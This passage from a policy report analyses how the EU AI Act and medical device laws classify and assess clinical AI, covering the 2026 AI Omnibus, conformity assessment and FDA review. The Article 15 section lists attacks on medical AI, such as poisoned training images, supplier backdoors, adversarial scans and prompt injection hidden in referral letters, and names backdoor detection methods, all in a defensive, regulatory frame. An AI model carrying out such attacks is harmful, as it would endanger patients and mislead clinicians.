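Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product before anyone sells it or puts it into use. The MDR and the IVDR are on the list, and the independent body for medical devices is a notified body.

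Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets through the label, the instructions and the advertising. If two companies sold the same model, one for diagnosing pneumonia and the other for teaching anatomy, only the first would be selling a medical device.

Most clinical AI systems that meet the first condition are themselves devices, such as a program that reads scans. Others are safety components of a larger device, such as a model that stops an infusion pump's flow when it detects a dangerous dose.

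The second condition excludes few AI devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the vast majority need assessment by a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk. The main exceptions are certain devices in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers assess themselves.

"High-risk" means something different in the device laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes MDR class I as low risk, IIa as low to medium, IIb as medium to high, and III as high. Software in class IIa needs a notified body, so a device with "low to medium" risk under the MDR is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The AI Act relies on the device laws' decision about who has to check a device and makes no separate estimate of how dangerous it is.

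### How Rule 11 decides the second condition

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR assigns software to a risk class. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, reproduces much of the current wording in its slides. The rule works as follows:

| What the software is intended to do | Possible consequence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Inform decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
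| Inform decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Serious harm to health, or surgery | IIb |
| Inform decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Anything less serious | IIa |
| Monitor vital signs | Immediate danger if they change | IIb |
| Monitor other bodily processes | Any | IIa |
| Anything else | Any | I |

The important boundary for the AI Act is between class I and class IIa. Software that informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, even if a mistake would do little harm. It must therefore be assessed by a notified body, which makes it high-risk if it uses AI.

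The boundaries between the higher classes make no difference to the AI Act classification, but they affect how closely a notified body examines the product under the MDR. They are also hard to apply, because Rule 11 is based on the harm a decision *may* cause, with no threshold for how likely that harm must be. A missed lung cancer may cause death, but a program that measures the width of an artery could also contribute to a fatal decision in an unusual case. A manufacturer and a notified body can reasonably disagree about which unlikely harms to count.

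Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects to this in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), arguing that Rule 11 systematically puts software into higher classes than a genuinely risk-based approach would. The objection is reasonable for software whose errors are minor and easy to notice. But the likelihood of harm is hard to estimate before a product is in use, and a rule based on it would depend heavily on the manufacturer's own figures.

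A higher class also means more time for manufacturers to get certified. When the MDR took effect in 2021, a shortage of notified bodies delayed certification. According to the European Commission, countries had designated 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR by December 2025.

Software that analyses tissue slides or blood samples comes under the IVDR, which has its own classes from A to D. Manufacturers can assess most class A products themselves, but a notified body must assess the others. A program that looks for cancer in tissue slides is in class C, so it too is high-risk under the AI Act.

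### The separate list in Annex III

Article 6(2) provides another route into the high-risk category. It covers the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, whether or not the system is a medical device. Three entries concern health care directly:

- systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, or set priorities for sending ambulances and other emergency services, and systems for triage of emergency patients;
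- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care;
- systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

The last two entries cover AI used to decide who gets care or insurance rather than how patients are treated. An insurer's model can be high-risk even if no clinician sees its output.

A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must document this judgment. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, and EU data protection law counts the automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling. A triage tool that scores individual patients would therefore probably remain high-risk even if a nurse made every final decision.

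For these health uses, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. A notified body examines the system only if another law, such as the MDR, requires it. An ambulance service's call-sorting software may therefore be high-risk even though no outside body examined it before use.

### Six systems classified

The table applies the current rules, including the changes made in 2026, to six systems.

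| System | High-risk? | Legal basis | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reader | Yes | Article 6(1), MDR class IIa or higher | Yes |
| Emergency-call triage tool | Yes | Annex III | Yes, but the start date is unclear if it is also a device |
| Transcription assistant | No, if it only transcribes | No medical purpose | No, for assistants that summarise |
| Class I software assessed by its maker | No | Fails the second condition of Article 6(1) | Mostly |
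| Sepsis score built and used in one hospital | Probably not under Article 6(1) | MDR exemption for in-house devices | No |
| General chatbot used by doctors | Usually not | No stated medical purpose | No, if the maker promotes medical use |

Software that reads chest X-rays is the easiest case to classify. It is a medical device because its manufacturer intends it to help diagnose disease, and it is in class IIa or higher because it informs diagnostic decisions. Software that only moves urgent scans up the reading list would probably be classified the same way, since it affects how soon a patient gets a diagnosis.

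Annex III explicitly lists emergency-call triage tools. Such a tool may also be a medical device if its maker intends it to recognise a particular condition, such as cardiac arrest, from what a caller says. It would then be high-risk by both routes and would need assessment by a notified body. The high-risk duties start eight months earlier for Annex III systems than for devices. It isn't obvious which date applies to a system that is both, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier one.

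Software that transcribes speech word for word has no medical purpose of its own, but an assistant that suggests a diagnosis at the end of its note is a medical device in class IIa or higher. Most current products fall between the two. They select which parts of a conversation go into the note, and the next doctor may choose a treatment based on it. A maker that describes such a product as an administrative aid can argue that it is not a medical device. The legal category of a summarising assistant is a poor guide to its danger, because a note that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient as badly as a wrong laboratory result.

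Software in the lowest device class, such as an app that predicts fertile days for couples who want to conceive, is not high-risk because no notified body has to assess it. However, a class I device with a measuring function needs a notified body only for that function, which may be enough to make the device high-risk under Article 6(1). Some older software that the MDR would now put in a higher class also remains on sale after a self-assessment under the EU's previous device law. Transitional rules allow this until the end of 2028.

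A weakness of this arrangement is that the manufacturer proposes the class of its own product, and no notified body checks a class I choice before sale. A company that wrongly puts its diagnostic software in class I avoids the outside assessment and, until someone notices, the AI Act's high-risk duties. National authorities can correct the classification later if they discover the mistake.

The sepsis score is harder to classify if a hospital trains the model on its own records and uses it only on its own wards. The score informs treatment for a condition that can kill, so a company selling it would need a notified body to assess it. But Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts a health institution from this requirement for devices it makes and uses itself, if it meets certain conditions. The hospital has to follow the MDR's general safety requirements, run a quality management system, and justify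 why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

Read literally, Article 6(1) therefore doesn't cover the hospital's sepsis score, because the MDR doesn't require anyone outside the hospital to assess it. The AI Act's condition could instead refer to what devices of this class normally require, which an exemption for the maker doesn't change. The literal reading seems stronger, but it would oddly mean fewer requirements for a model that no outsider had examined than for an identical one that had been assessed externally. The hospital could also lose the exemption, since a commercial sepsis score might well be an equivalent product. And if the emergency department used the score to decide which patients to see first, Annex III could make it high-risk anyway.

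In-house software is also common in academic medicine. TMF (2026), a German association for medical research networks, wants legislators to add provisions on in-house manufacture and cooperation between institutions to the current reform of the device laws.

Whether a general chatbot is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states, not on whether doctors ask it about drugs. Most makers of general chatbots describe them as tools for many tasks. Advertising counts too, so a maker that promotes its chatbot to doctors for diagnosis might have to treat it as a device, whatever the terms of use say. Cases in between are unsettled, such as a version sold to hospitals for "clinical questions" with a warning not to rely on the answers.

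A company or hospital that builds a clinical product on a general model takes on the provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The advice tool in the Kenyan clinics would be an example if someone offered it in the EU, because it had a clear medical purpose that GPT-4o, the model it ran on, did not have.

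### What the AI Omnibus changed

On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The start dates for high-risk duties are now:

| Route into the high-risk category | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
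| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other products under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission wanted the start date for the duties to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected that in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties could now start before the standards that explain how to meet them are finished.

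Systems already on the market get further relief. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray reader launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside them for years. Cuatrecasas describes this rule for high-risk systems in general. If authorities treat retraining as a significant design change, a manufacturer that retrains a model that has lost accuracy on new patients or scanners could face the full set of duties, which it would avoid by leaving the outdated model alone.

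The AI Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component through a new Article 6(1a), which applies from 2 August 2028 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The original definition covers any component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health, safety or property. According to Taylor Wessing, being part of a regulated device no longer by itself makes an AI system high-risk if the system's function is user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience, or quality control. This exemption does not apply if a failure would endanger health or safety.

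The change has a limited effect on clinical AI because it concerns components, and an X-ray reader or a sepsis score sold by a company is a product in its own right. It could exempt a model that predicts when a CT scanner needs maintenance. But a model that checks whether scans are sharp enough to read is a form of quality control, and if it approves a blurred image, a radiologist may miss a tumour. The manufacturer still has to work out what happens when the component fails, and the 2025 joint EU guidance on the device laws and the AI Act does little to clarify the term.

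The most disputed question was whether medical devices should stay in Section A of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law, but not to those in Section B. Parliament proposed moving every product law to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery and left medical devices in Section A.

The AI Omnibus lets the Commission reduce duplication by limiting the AI Act's application where a product law already contains equivalent requirements for AI. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Until it does, manufacturers of AI devices have to prepare for both sets of rules.

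### The proposal to move medical devices to Section B

A separate proposal would reverse that outcome. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and the IVDR (COM(2025) 1023). An evaluation had found that the existing device rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Article 4 of the proposal would move the two device laws from Section A to Section B.

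Machinery shows what Section B means in practice. According to Cuatrecasas, only Article 6(1), some closing articles and a provision on real-world testing in the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission has to write the substantive requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028. An X-ray reader in Section B would still be called high-risk, because Article 6(1) would still apply. But its manufacturer would have only those high-risk duties that had been added to the device laws.

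The proposal would also amend Rule 11. TMF describes the aim as placing more systems in lower risk classes. This could matter as much as the move to Section B, because a program that drops from class IIa to class I no longer needs a notified body and so no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1). Some clinical software would then leave the high-risk category even if Parliament and the Council kept medical devices in Section A. That software would also lose its outside assessment under the MDR, which the move to Section B alone would leave in place.

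Bitkom supports moving medical devices out of Section A but warns that AI devices could still be high-risk under Article 6(2) because of the Annex III list, and it wants legislators to prevent this. If devices moved without that change, a tool that sorts emergency patients would be subject to the AI Act's full duties, while a program that looks for cancer in a scan would not. That difference is hard to justify on medical grounds. Bitkom's solution would remove the duties from both, but legislators could also remove the difference by leaving devices in Section A.

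Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with certain changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its general approach, the position it takes into negotiations, on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte* by TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. After the committee vote, the association warned of exemptions from the AI Act, and after the Council's decision it warned of weaker AI safety requirements. Its criticism suggests that both institutions are willing to apply the AI Act less strictly to medical devices. Devices remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on one text.

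### The arguments for and against the move

Industry mainly argues that the rules duplicate requirements. MedTech Europe, the European trade association for device makers, campaigned with BVMed and others to let manufacturers meet the requirements for high-risk AI through the device laws alone (Taylor Wessing summarises their position). In May 2026 it backed the overall direction of the Commission's reform, saying that the reform would reduce unpredictability and administrative duplication, but asked for targeted changes (MedTech Europe, 2026).

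BVMed makes the same argument in more detail. The MDR already requires conformity assessment, supervision by notified bodies, market surveillance and monitoring after sale, and two parallel laws can conflict, so BVMed argues that requirements from a general law should become part of the MDR. This is persuasive where procedures overlap, since writing two risk management files for the same X-ray reader would make no patient safer. It is less persuasive for training data, because the MDR has no specific rules on it for new checks to duplicate.

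The AI Omnibus also weakens the case for the move, because it lets the Commission remove duplicate requirements one at a time. Manufacturers could reply that this power doesn't help them until the Commission uses it, and that they have to start preparing for August 2028 now.

The German Medical Association expects legal uncertainty and weaker protection for patients if the AI Act's requirements stop applying to devices before new ones take effect in the MDR (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). It asks legislators either to delete the move or to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties for deployers (Article 26) into the MDR.

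The first part of this argument is weaker than it appears because the high-risk duties for devices don't start until August 2028, so patients cannot lose the protection they provide before then. If the reform takes effect earlier, only the device laws would apply, as they do now. The risk is that this continues indefinitely, because the Commission may be slow to write the replacement rules or may write weaker ones. The machinery law sets a deadline for writing such rules, and a similar deadline for devices would answer much of the objection.

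The request about Article 26 raises a separate issue, because the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, while Article 26 would make hospitals responsible for how they use a high-risk system. Many of the failures described above arise inside the hospital, when a laboratory test changes or a clinician trusts a wrong suggestion. If legislators copied only the manufacturers' duties into the MDR, nobody would have a specific duty under either law to deal with those causes on the ward. This is the association's better argument, and industry's complaint about duplication doesn't address it.

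TÜV-Verband, the TÜV association, objects partly to the process. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), it points out that Parliament and the Council had agreed only in May to keep devices fully within the AI Act. It accuses supporters of the move of using a reform meant to cut bureaucracy as a pretext for removing the AI rules. Legislators are entitled to change their minds, so this objection has little bearing on which rules are better. But the reversal leaves manufacturers preparing for duties that may never apply to them, and a company that waits for the outcome may have too little time to comply if the move fails.

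Both sides have money at stake, since MedTech Europe's members would pay for additional assessments and several of the TÜV association's members are notified bodies that would be paid to carry them out. The doctors' association has less to gain financially, although its members would have to work with any duties Article 26 imposes on hospitals.

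## What EU conformity assessment examines

A notified body currently checks an AI medical device only against the EU's medical device laws. If medical devices stay in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, the same procedure will also cover the Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028. The notified body audits the manufacturer and reads its documents, but the manufacturer runs nearly all of the tests.

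### One device from file to CE mark

Suppose a company builds software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays and classifies it as class IIb under the MDR. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and a hospital that uses the software is the deployer.

The company compiles a technical file with the software's intended purpose, design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. It also sets up a quality management system, the written procedures it follows to design, test, change and monitor its products. Then it applies to a notified body, which it chooses and pays, and declares that it has not made the same application to another one. The declaration prevents simultaneous applications to several notified bodies, but a company can still choose one with a lenient reputation.

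The notified body audits the quality management system at the company's premises and reviews the technical file. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, it reviews files by sampling, so it may check only one representative product from a group of similar ones before issuing the certificate. The certificate is valid for at most five years. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product, and adds the CE mark with the notified body's number.

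The notified body returns for an audit at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. The company must tell it about planned changes that could affect safety or performance, and the notified body decides whether those changes need a new assessment.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company keeps one technical file, one declaration and one CE mark for both the AI Act and medical device law. Small and mid-sized companies may fill in a simplified form for the AI part of the file, and notified bodies must accept it.

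### What the MDR already requires

Annex I of the MDR requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and the manufacturer must develop it according to the state of the art. Risk management must include information security. The manufacturer must also specify the minimum hardware, network features and security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. An X-ray reader that accepted images from any computer on the hospital network without checking the sender would probably not meet these requirements.

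The MDR doesn't mention poisoned training data or adversarial examples. A notified body could still ask about them, since a manufacturer that ignores well-known attacks isn't really following the state of the art. But a manufacturer could satisfy many reviewers with encryption, passwords and timely security updates.

The MDR is stricter about clinical evidence. The manufacturer must show, with clinical data, that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For software that reads X-rays, this usually means showing that it correctly identifies the finding and that the finding helps doctors diagnose the disease. A new clinical investigation is generally compulsory only for implants and class III devices, so the manufacturer can usually rely on a study of stored X-rays. The MDR does not specify how many hospitals the X-rays must come from.

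### What the AI Act adds to the file

Article 43(3) of the AI Act keeps the existing conformity assessment procedure for medical devices and adds the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 to it. The AI Omnibus added an assessment of the company's quality management system. Article 17 requires that system to cover how the company acquires, labels, filters and stores data.

Article 9 requires the company to manage risk throughout the product's life. The company has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. This is useful because a company that chooses a threshold after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through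 design or technical information. The company can't patch a hospital's old image archive, for example, but it can warn the hospital that the software depends on the archive being secure.

Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation and testing. The company must document where the data came from, how it labelled them, and what it assumes they measure. For a sepsis score trained on billing codes, the company would have to explain why those codes are a good enough sign of sepsis. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and reflect the setting where hospitals will use the system. A company that trains and tests its model on data from that kind of setting is legally presumed to meet this last requirement.

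The company must also look for biases that could harm patients, which may require sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus added, allows a company to use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, if not before.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. The maker of an X-ray reader can therefore decide whether to log the image and the model version or just the time and the score. The maker and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for a cancer detection tool, because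 a cancer that the model misses may be discovered a year later.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the company tested, and any known circumstances that could reduce them. The instructions must also give results for particular groups of patients "when appropriate".

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article names automation bias, but only requires that the system help overseers "remain aware" of it. Under this wording, one notified body might accept a warning in the training material, while another might ask for a reader study with deliberately wrong suggestions, like the mammography experiments described earlier.

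### Article 15 read closely

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with most of the failures in this report. It requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The table compares the article's wording with the failures described so far.

| Failure | Closest wording in Article 15 | Doubt about the wording |
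|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training images | "data poisoning" | None |
| Backdoor in a model from a supplier | "model poisoning" | None |
| Scan altered to fool the model | "adversarial examples" | None |
| Forged tumour in a scan | General duty to resist attacks | The model reads the forged image correctly |
| Instruction hidden in a referral letter | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Prompt injection is not mentioned |
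| False document in a reference library | General duty to resist attacks | The library is neither training data nor part of the model |
| Patient data extracted from a model | "confidentiality attacks" | No definition |
| New scanner or different patients | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Distribution shift is not mentioned |
| Alerts that change later records | "feedback loops" | Covers only systems that keep learning after sale |

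The law's list of attacks is incomplete, but a manufacturer could not reasonably ignore prompt injection just because the list omits it. The law requires measures against the listed attacks "where appropriate", as part of a general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

The general duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which makes it less clear whose attacks count. A hospital in a federated learning project is authorised to submit model updates, and a clinic is authorised to send scans to an insurer. Neither is authorised to send manipulated ones, so the duty should probably be read as covering their attacks too. The list also doesn't limit data poisoning to outsiders.

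*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning research, non-adversarial robustness often means robustness to distribution shift, which is a change in the data such as that caused by a new X-ray machine. On that reading, Article 15 requires a manufacturer to prepare for new scanners. But the system only has to be "as resilient as possible", and a manufacturer can argue that no model can be accurate on every future scanner.

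The same paper notes that feedback loops can cause distribution shift. Article 15 requires developers to address such loops only in systems that continue to learn after sale. This excludes a sepsis score with fixed weights, even though its alerts change treatment and therefore the patient records. If the developer later trains a new version on those records, Article 10 partly covers the problem, because the required search for bias must pay particular attention to outputs that influence future inputs.

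Article 15 of the AI Act sets no numerical threshold or test method. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and manufacturers to declare their accuracy figures. In practice, the manufacturer proposes what level is appropriate and the notified body decides whether to accept it.

This could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies test equally good X-ray readers against adversarial examples. One lets the attack change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 in a single step, while the other allows eight levels and a hundred steps. Stronger attacks generally succeed more often, so the first company might report that its software withstood 90% of attacks and the second 20%, to use invented figures. Both can truthfully write that they tested against adversarial examples, but the company that tested harder would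 have the worse figure in its instructions.

The two companies could also count successful attacks differently. Clusmann and colleagues, for example, subtracted the lesions that the models missed without an attack.

The law reasonably omits a threshold, because the same article applies to lifts, toys and sepsis scores, and no single number would suit them all. The law also omits a test method, which this variety doesn't explain. Legislators left the method to technical standards.

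### When a notified body can see the data or test the model

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies several powers. The table below, based on the European Commission's *Annex VII*, summarises those that Article 43(3) applies to medical devices.

| Power | Condition |
|---|---|
| Full access to training, validation and testing data | Relevant, and necessary for the notified body's task |
| Require more evidence or further tests from the manufacturer | Needed for a proper assessment |
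| Run its own tests | The manufacturer's tests are not satisfactory |
| Access to the trained model and its parameters | All other reasonable means have failed, and the notified body gives reasons |
| Refuse approval until the company retrains the model | The training data do not meet the requirements |

If a notified body is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It doesn't always need the model's parameters, because it can send altered images to the finished product and record the outputs, as an outside attacker would.

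Searching for a backdoor in an image model is harder, because detection methods such as spectral signatures and activation clustering use activations from inside the manufacturer's model. A notified body could therefore use these methods only after exhausting its other options, unless the manufacturer agreed to run them. If the manufacturer has never looked for poisoned images, the notified body can require it to do so.

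Access to the manufacturer's data may not be enough for an independent check. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, asks in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) for access to manufacturers' data sets in compliance with the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and, if necessary, to independent data for additional testing. The request is reasonable because if a model has learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, repeating the test on the manufacturer's own images will give the same inflated result. The AI Act gives notified bodies no right to other hospitals' records. The European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health records, could eventually supply some, but most of its rules on such reuse don't apply until March 2029.

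Annex VII also lets notified bodies run additional tests on systems with an AI Act certificate during audits after approval. A medical device, however, gets only a device certificate, because Article 43(3) does not apply the paragraph on issuing AI Act certificates to it. Legislators presumably meant the power to cover devices as well, since Article 43(3) applies the whole passage on audits to them, but a manufacturer that didn't want extra tests could dispute this.

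### Standards that are not ready

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and notified bodies presume that the product of a company that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Companies may use other methods if they show that those methods meet the requirements.

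For AI that reads X-rays, a standard on robustness could specify which attacks to test, how strong to make them and how to report the results. The two companies in the earlier example would then have comparable figures. The standard could still let the manufacturer set the pass mark.

The AI Act standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites this in its recitals as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, ahead of the drafts on robustness and cybersecurity. Device makers already follow ISO 13485 for quality management, but it predates the AI Act and does not cover some Article 17 requirements, such as detailed procedures for data.

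If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. The AI Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These joint standards are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for each law, so they will probably come later.

Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This shortcut is of little use for medical devices because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that the MDR or the IVDR covers.

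The Commission may also limit or remove requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 wherever device law gives equal or better protection. Its delegated acts on this duplication are due by 2 August 2027. Article 15 covers attacks on training data and models, which the MDR's general duty on information security doesn't mention. If the Commission treated the two as equivalent, manufacturers would lose the clearest instruction to test for those attacks.

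### Retraining and other changes

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the company did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining an AI X-ray reader on images from new scanners could qualify, because it may change the accuracy that the notified body approved.

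A company can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance. The technical file must describe the planned changes and how the company will keep the system compliant. The relevant sentence in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn after sale, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system. A company that retrains a fixed model once a year can therefore also use such a plan.

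The MDR has its own rules on changes. The main guidance on applying it together with the AI Act is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from the EU's AI Board and the MDCG (2025), the group of national device authorities. It isn't legally binding, but notified bodies usually follow such guidance. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that changes the company planned in advance and the notified body assessed at the outset count neither as substantial modifications under the AI Act nor as changes to the certified device. The company has to assess any other change separately under each law, because a substantial modification is not the same as a significant change under the MDR (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2026).

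Much then depends on the plan the notified body approves. Suppose the X-ray reader has a sensitivity of 90%, and the company plans to release any retrained version that finds at least 88% of the pneumonias in a fixed set of 200 positive images. A version with a true sensitivity of only 85% would pass by chance about 14% of the time. If the company trained five such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 52%, assuming independent results. The true chance is lower because results on the same images would not be fully independent, but the plan should still limit how many versions the company may try.

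*Decoding MDCG 2025-6* (Sobande, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers adversarial inputs, secure updates, and the effect of retraining on the clinical evaluation. If a company retrains a model after testing it in a reader study, the study describes a version that hospitals no longer use. A plan for retraining should therefore state when new clinical evidence is needed as well as new software tests.

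### Duties after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to actively and systematically collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The notified body reviews the plan for this monitoring because it is part of the technical file. The manufacturer can combine the monitoring with the post-market surveillance that the MDR already requires.

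The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan by February 2026. The AI Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives manufacturers more flexibility, but also makes it easier to write a plan that consists mainly of waiting for complaints. The word "actively" in Article 72 should give a notified body grounds to reject such a plan.

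The manufacturer depends on hospitals for much of the data, and Article 26 also gives hospitals duties. A hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, a hospital that installs a new scanner would have to check whether the X-ray reader is suitable for the scanner's images. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk to patients, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

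The notified body examines the manufacturer, not the hospital. It can check that the instructions tell the hospital what to monitor, but not whether ward staff monitor it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also limits the hospital's monitoring duty to what the instructions describe, so vague instructions lead to weak monitoring.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Examples might include a model that missed far more cancers in one ethnic group or one that revealed patients' records. Manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries under the MDR instead, within the same time limits.

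The MDR also requires manufacturers to send the authorities a trend report when less serious incidents rise by a statistically significant amount and the rise could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Trend reports are better suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy than reports of single events are. But manufacturers can count only the errors they learn about, and clinicians report few errors.

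### Who will do the assessing

Notified bodies for medical devices have long experience with clinical evidence and software development, but searching a data set for poisoned images takes different skills. Under the AI Act, a notified body needs staff who know the relevant types of AI system. Its application for designation must specify which types it will assess, using the codes in Annex XIV. The X-ray reader must be assessed by a notified body with codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images. A sepsis score falls under structured data and a diagnostic chatbot under generative AI, while agents share a code with other emerging technologies. The manufacturer of a hospital agent that can order tests may have few notified bodies to choose from, even if many can assess X-ray software.

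The remaining deadlines are close together:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and product-law procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts on duplicate requirements |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
| 28 January 2028 | Device notified bodies' applications for AI Act designation |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices begin |

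A notified body that applies on the last day would have about six months to obtain its designation. The AI Omnibus is meant to shorten the process by allowing a single application and assessment under the AI Act and the product law, but only where the product law provides for this. Until it is designated, a device notified body may assess compliance with AI Act requirements if its national authority has already checked its independence and AI expertise under the device laws.

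It isn't clear how long this interim power lasts. A recital in the AI Omnibus describes it as lasting 18 months, until January 2028, which is before the duties for devices begin. Article 43(3) sets January 2028 as the deadline for applying for designation, but gives no end date for the power. The article takes precedence over the recital, so a notified body that applied in time can probably continue while it waits. A manufacturer that needs a certificate in the summer of 2028 would be safer with a notified body that is already designated.

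## How the United States regulates the same risks

In the United States, the FDA itself usually reviews clinical AI devices before sale, whereas the EU leaves this to notified bodies. A statute gives the FDA firm powers over ordinary cybersecurity, such as security updates, but the agency has so far published only draft guidance on poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

### How an AI device reaches the market

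Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks a device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If they work differently, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

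According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI under the same conditions. A neural network that reads X-rays could therefore use an older program that follows hand-written rules as its predicate. That program has no training data, so the comparison does not show how well the new product should resist poisoning.

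Small losses can also add up over a chain of predicates. Suppose the FDA accepted any new X-ray reader whose sensitivity was at most two percentage points below its predicate's (a hypothetical margin). After five generations, sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 80%, even though every product passed its comparison.

The FDA can still ask about new threats. Its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption to withstand a recently discovered threat. If the company can't supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the product not equivalent to its predicate. A reviewer could reason the same way about a newly published attack on X-ray models. But while encryption is an accepted remedy, no remedy fully stops adversarial examples, and a company could also reply that its predicate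 is just as vulnerable.

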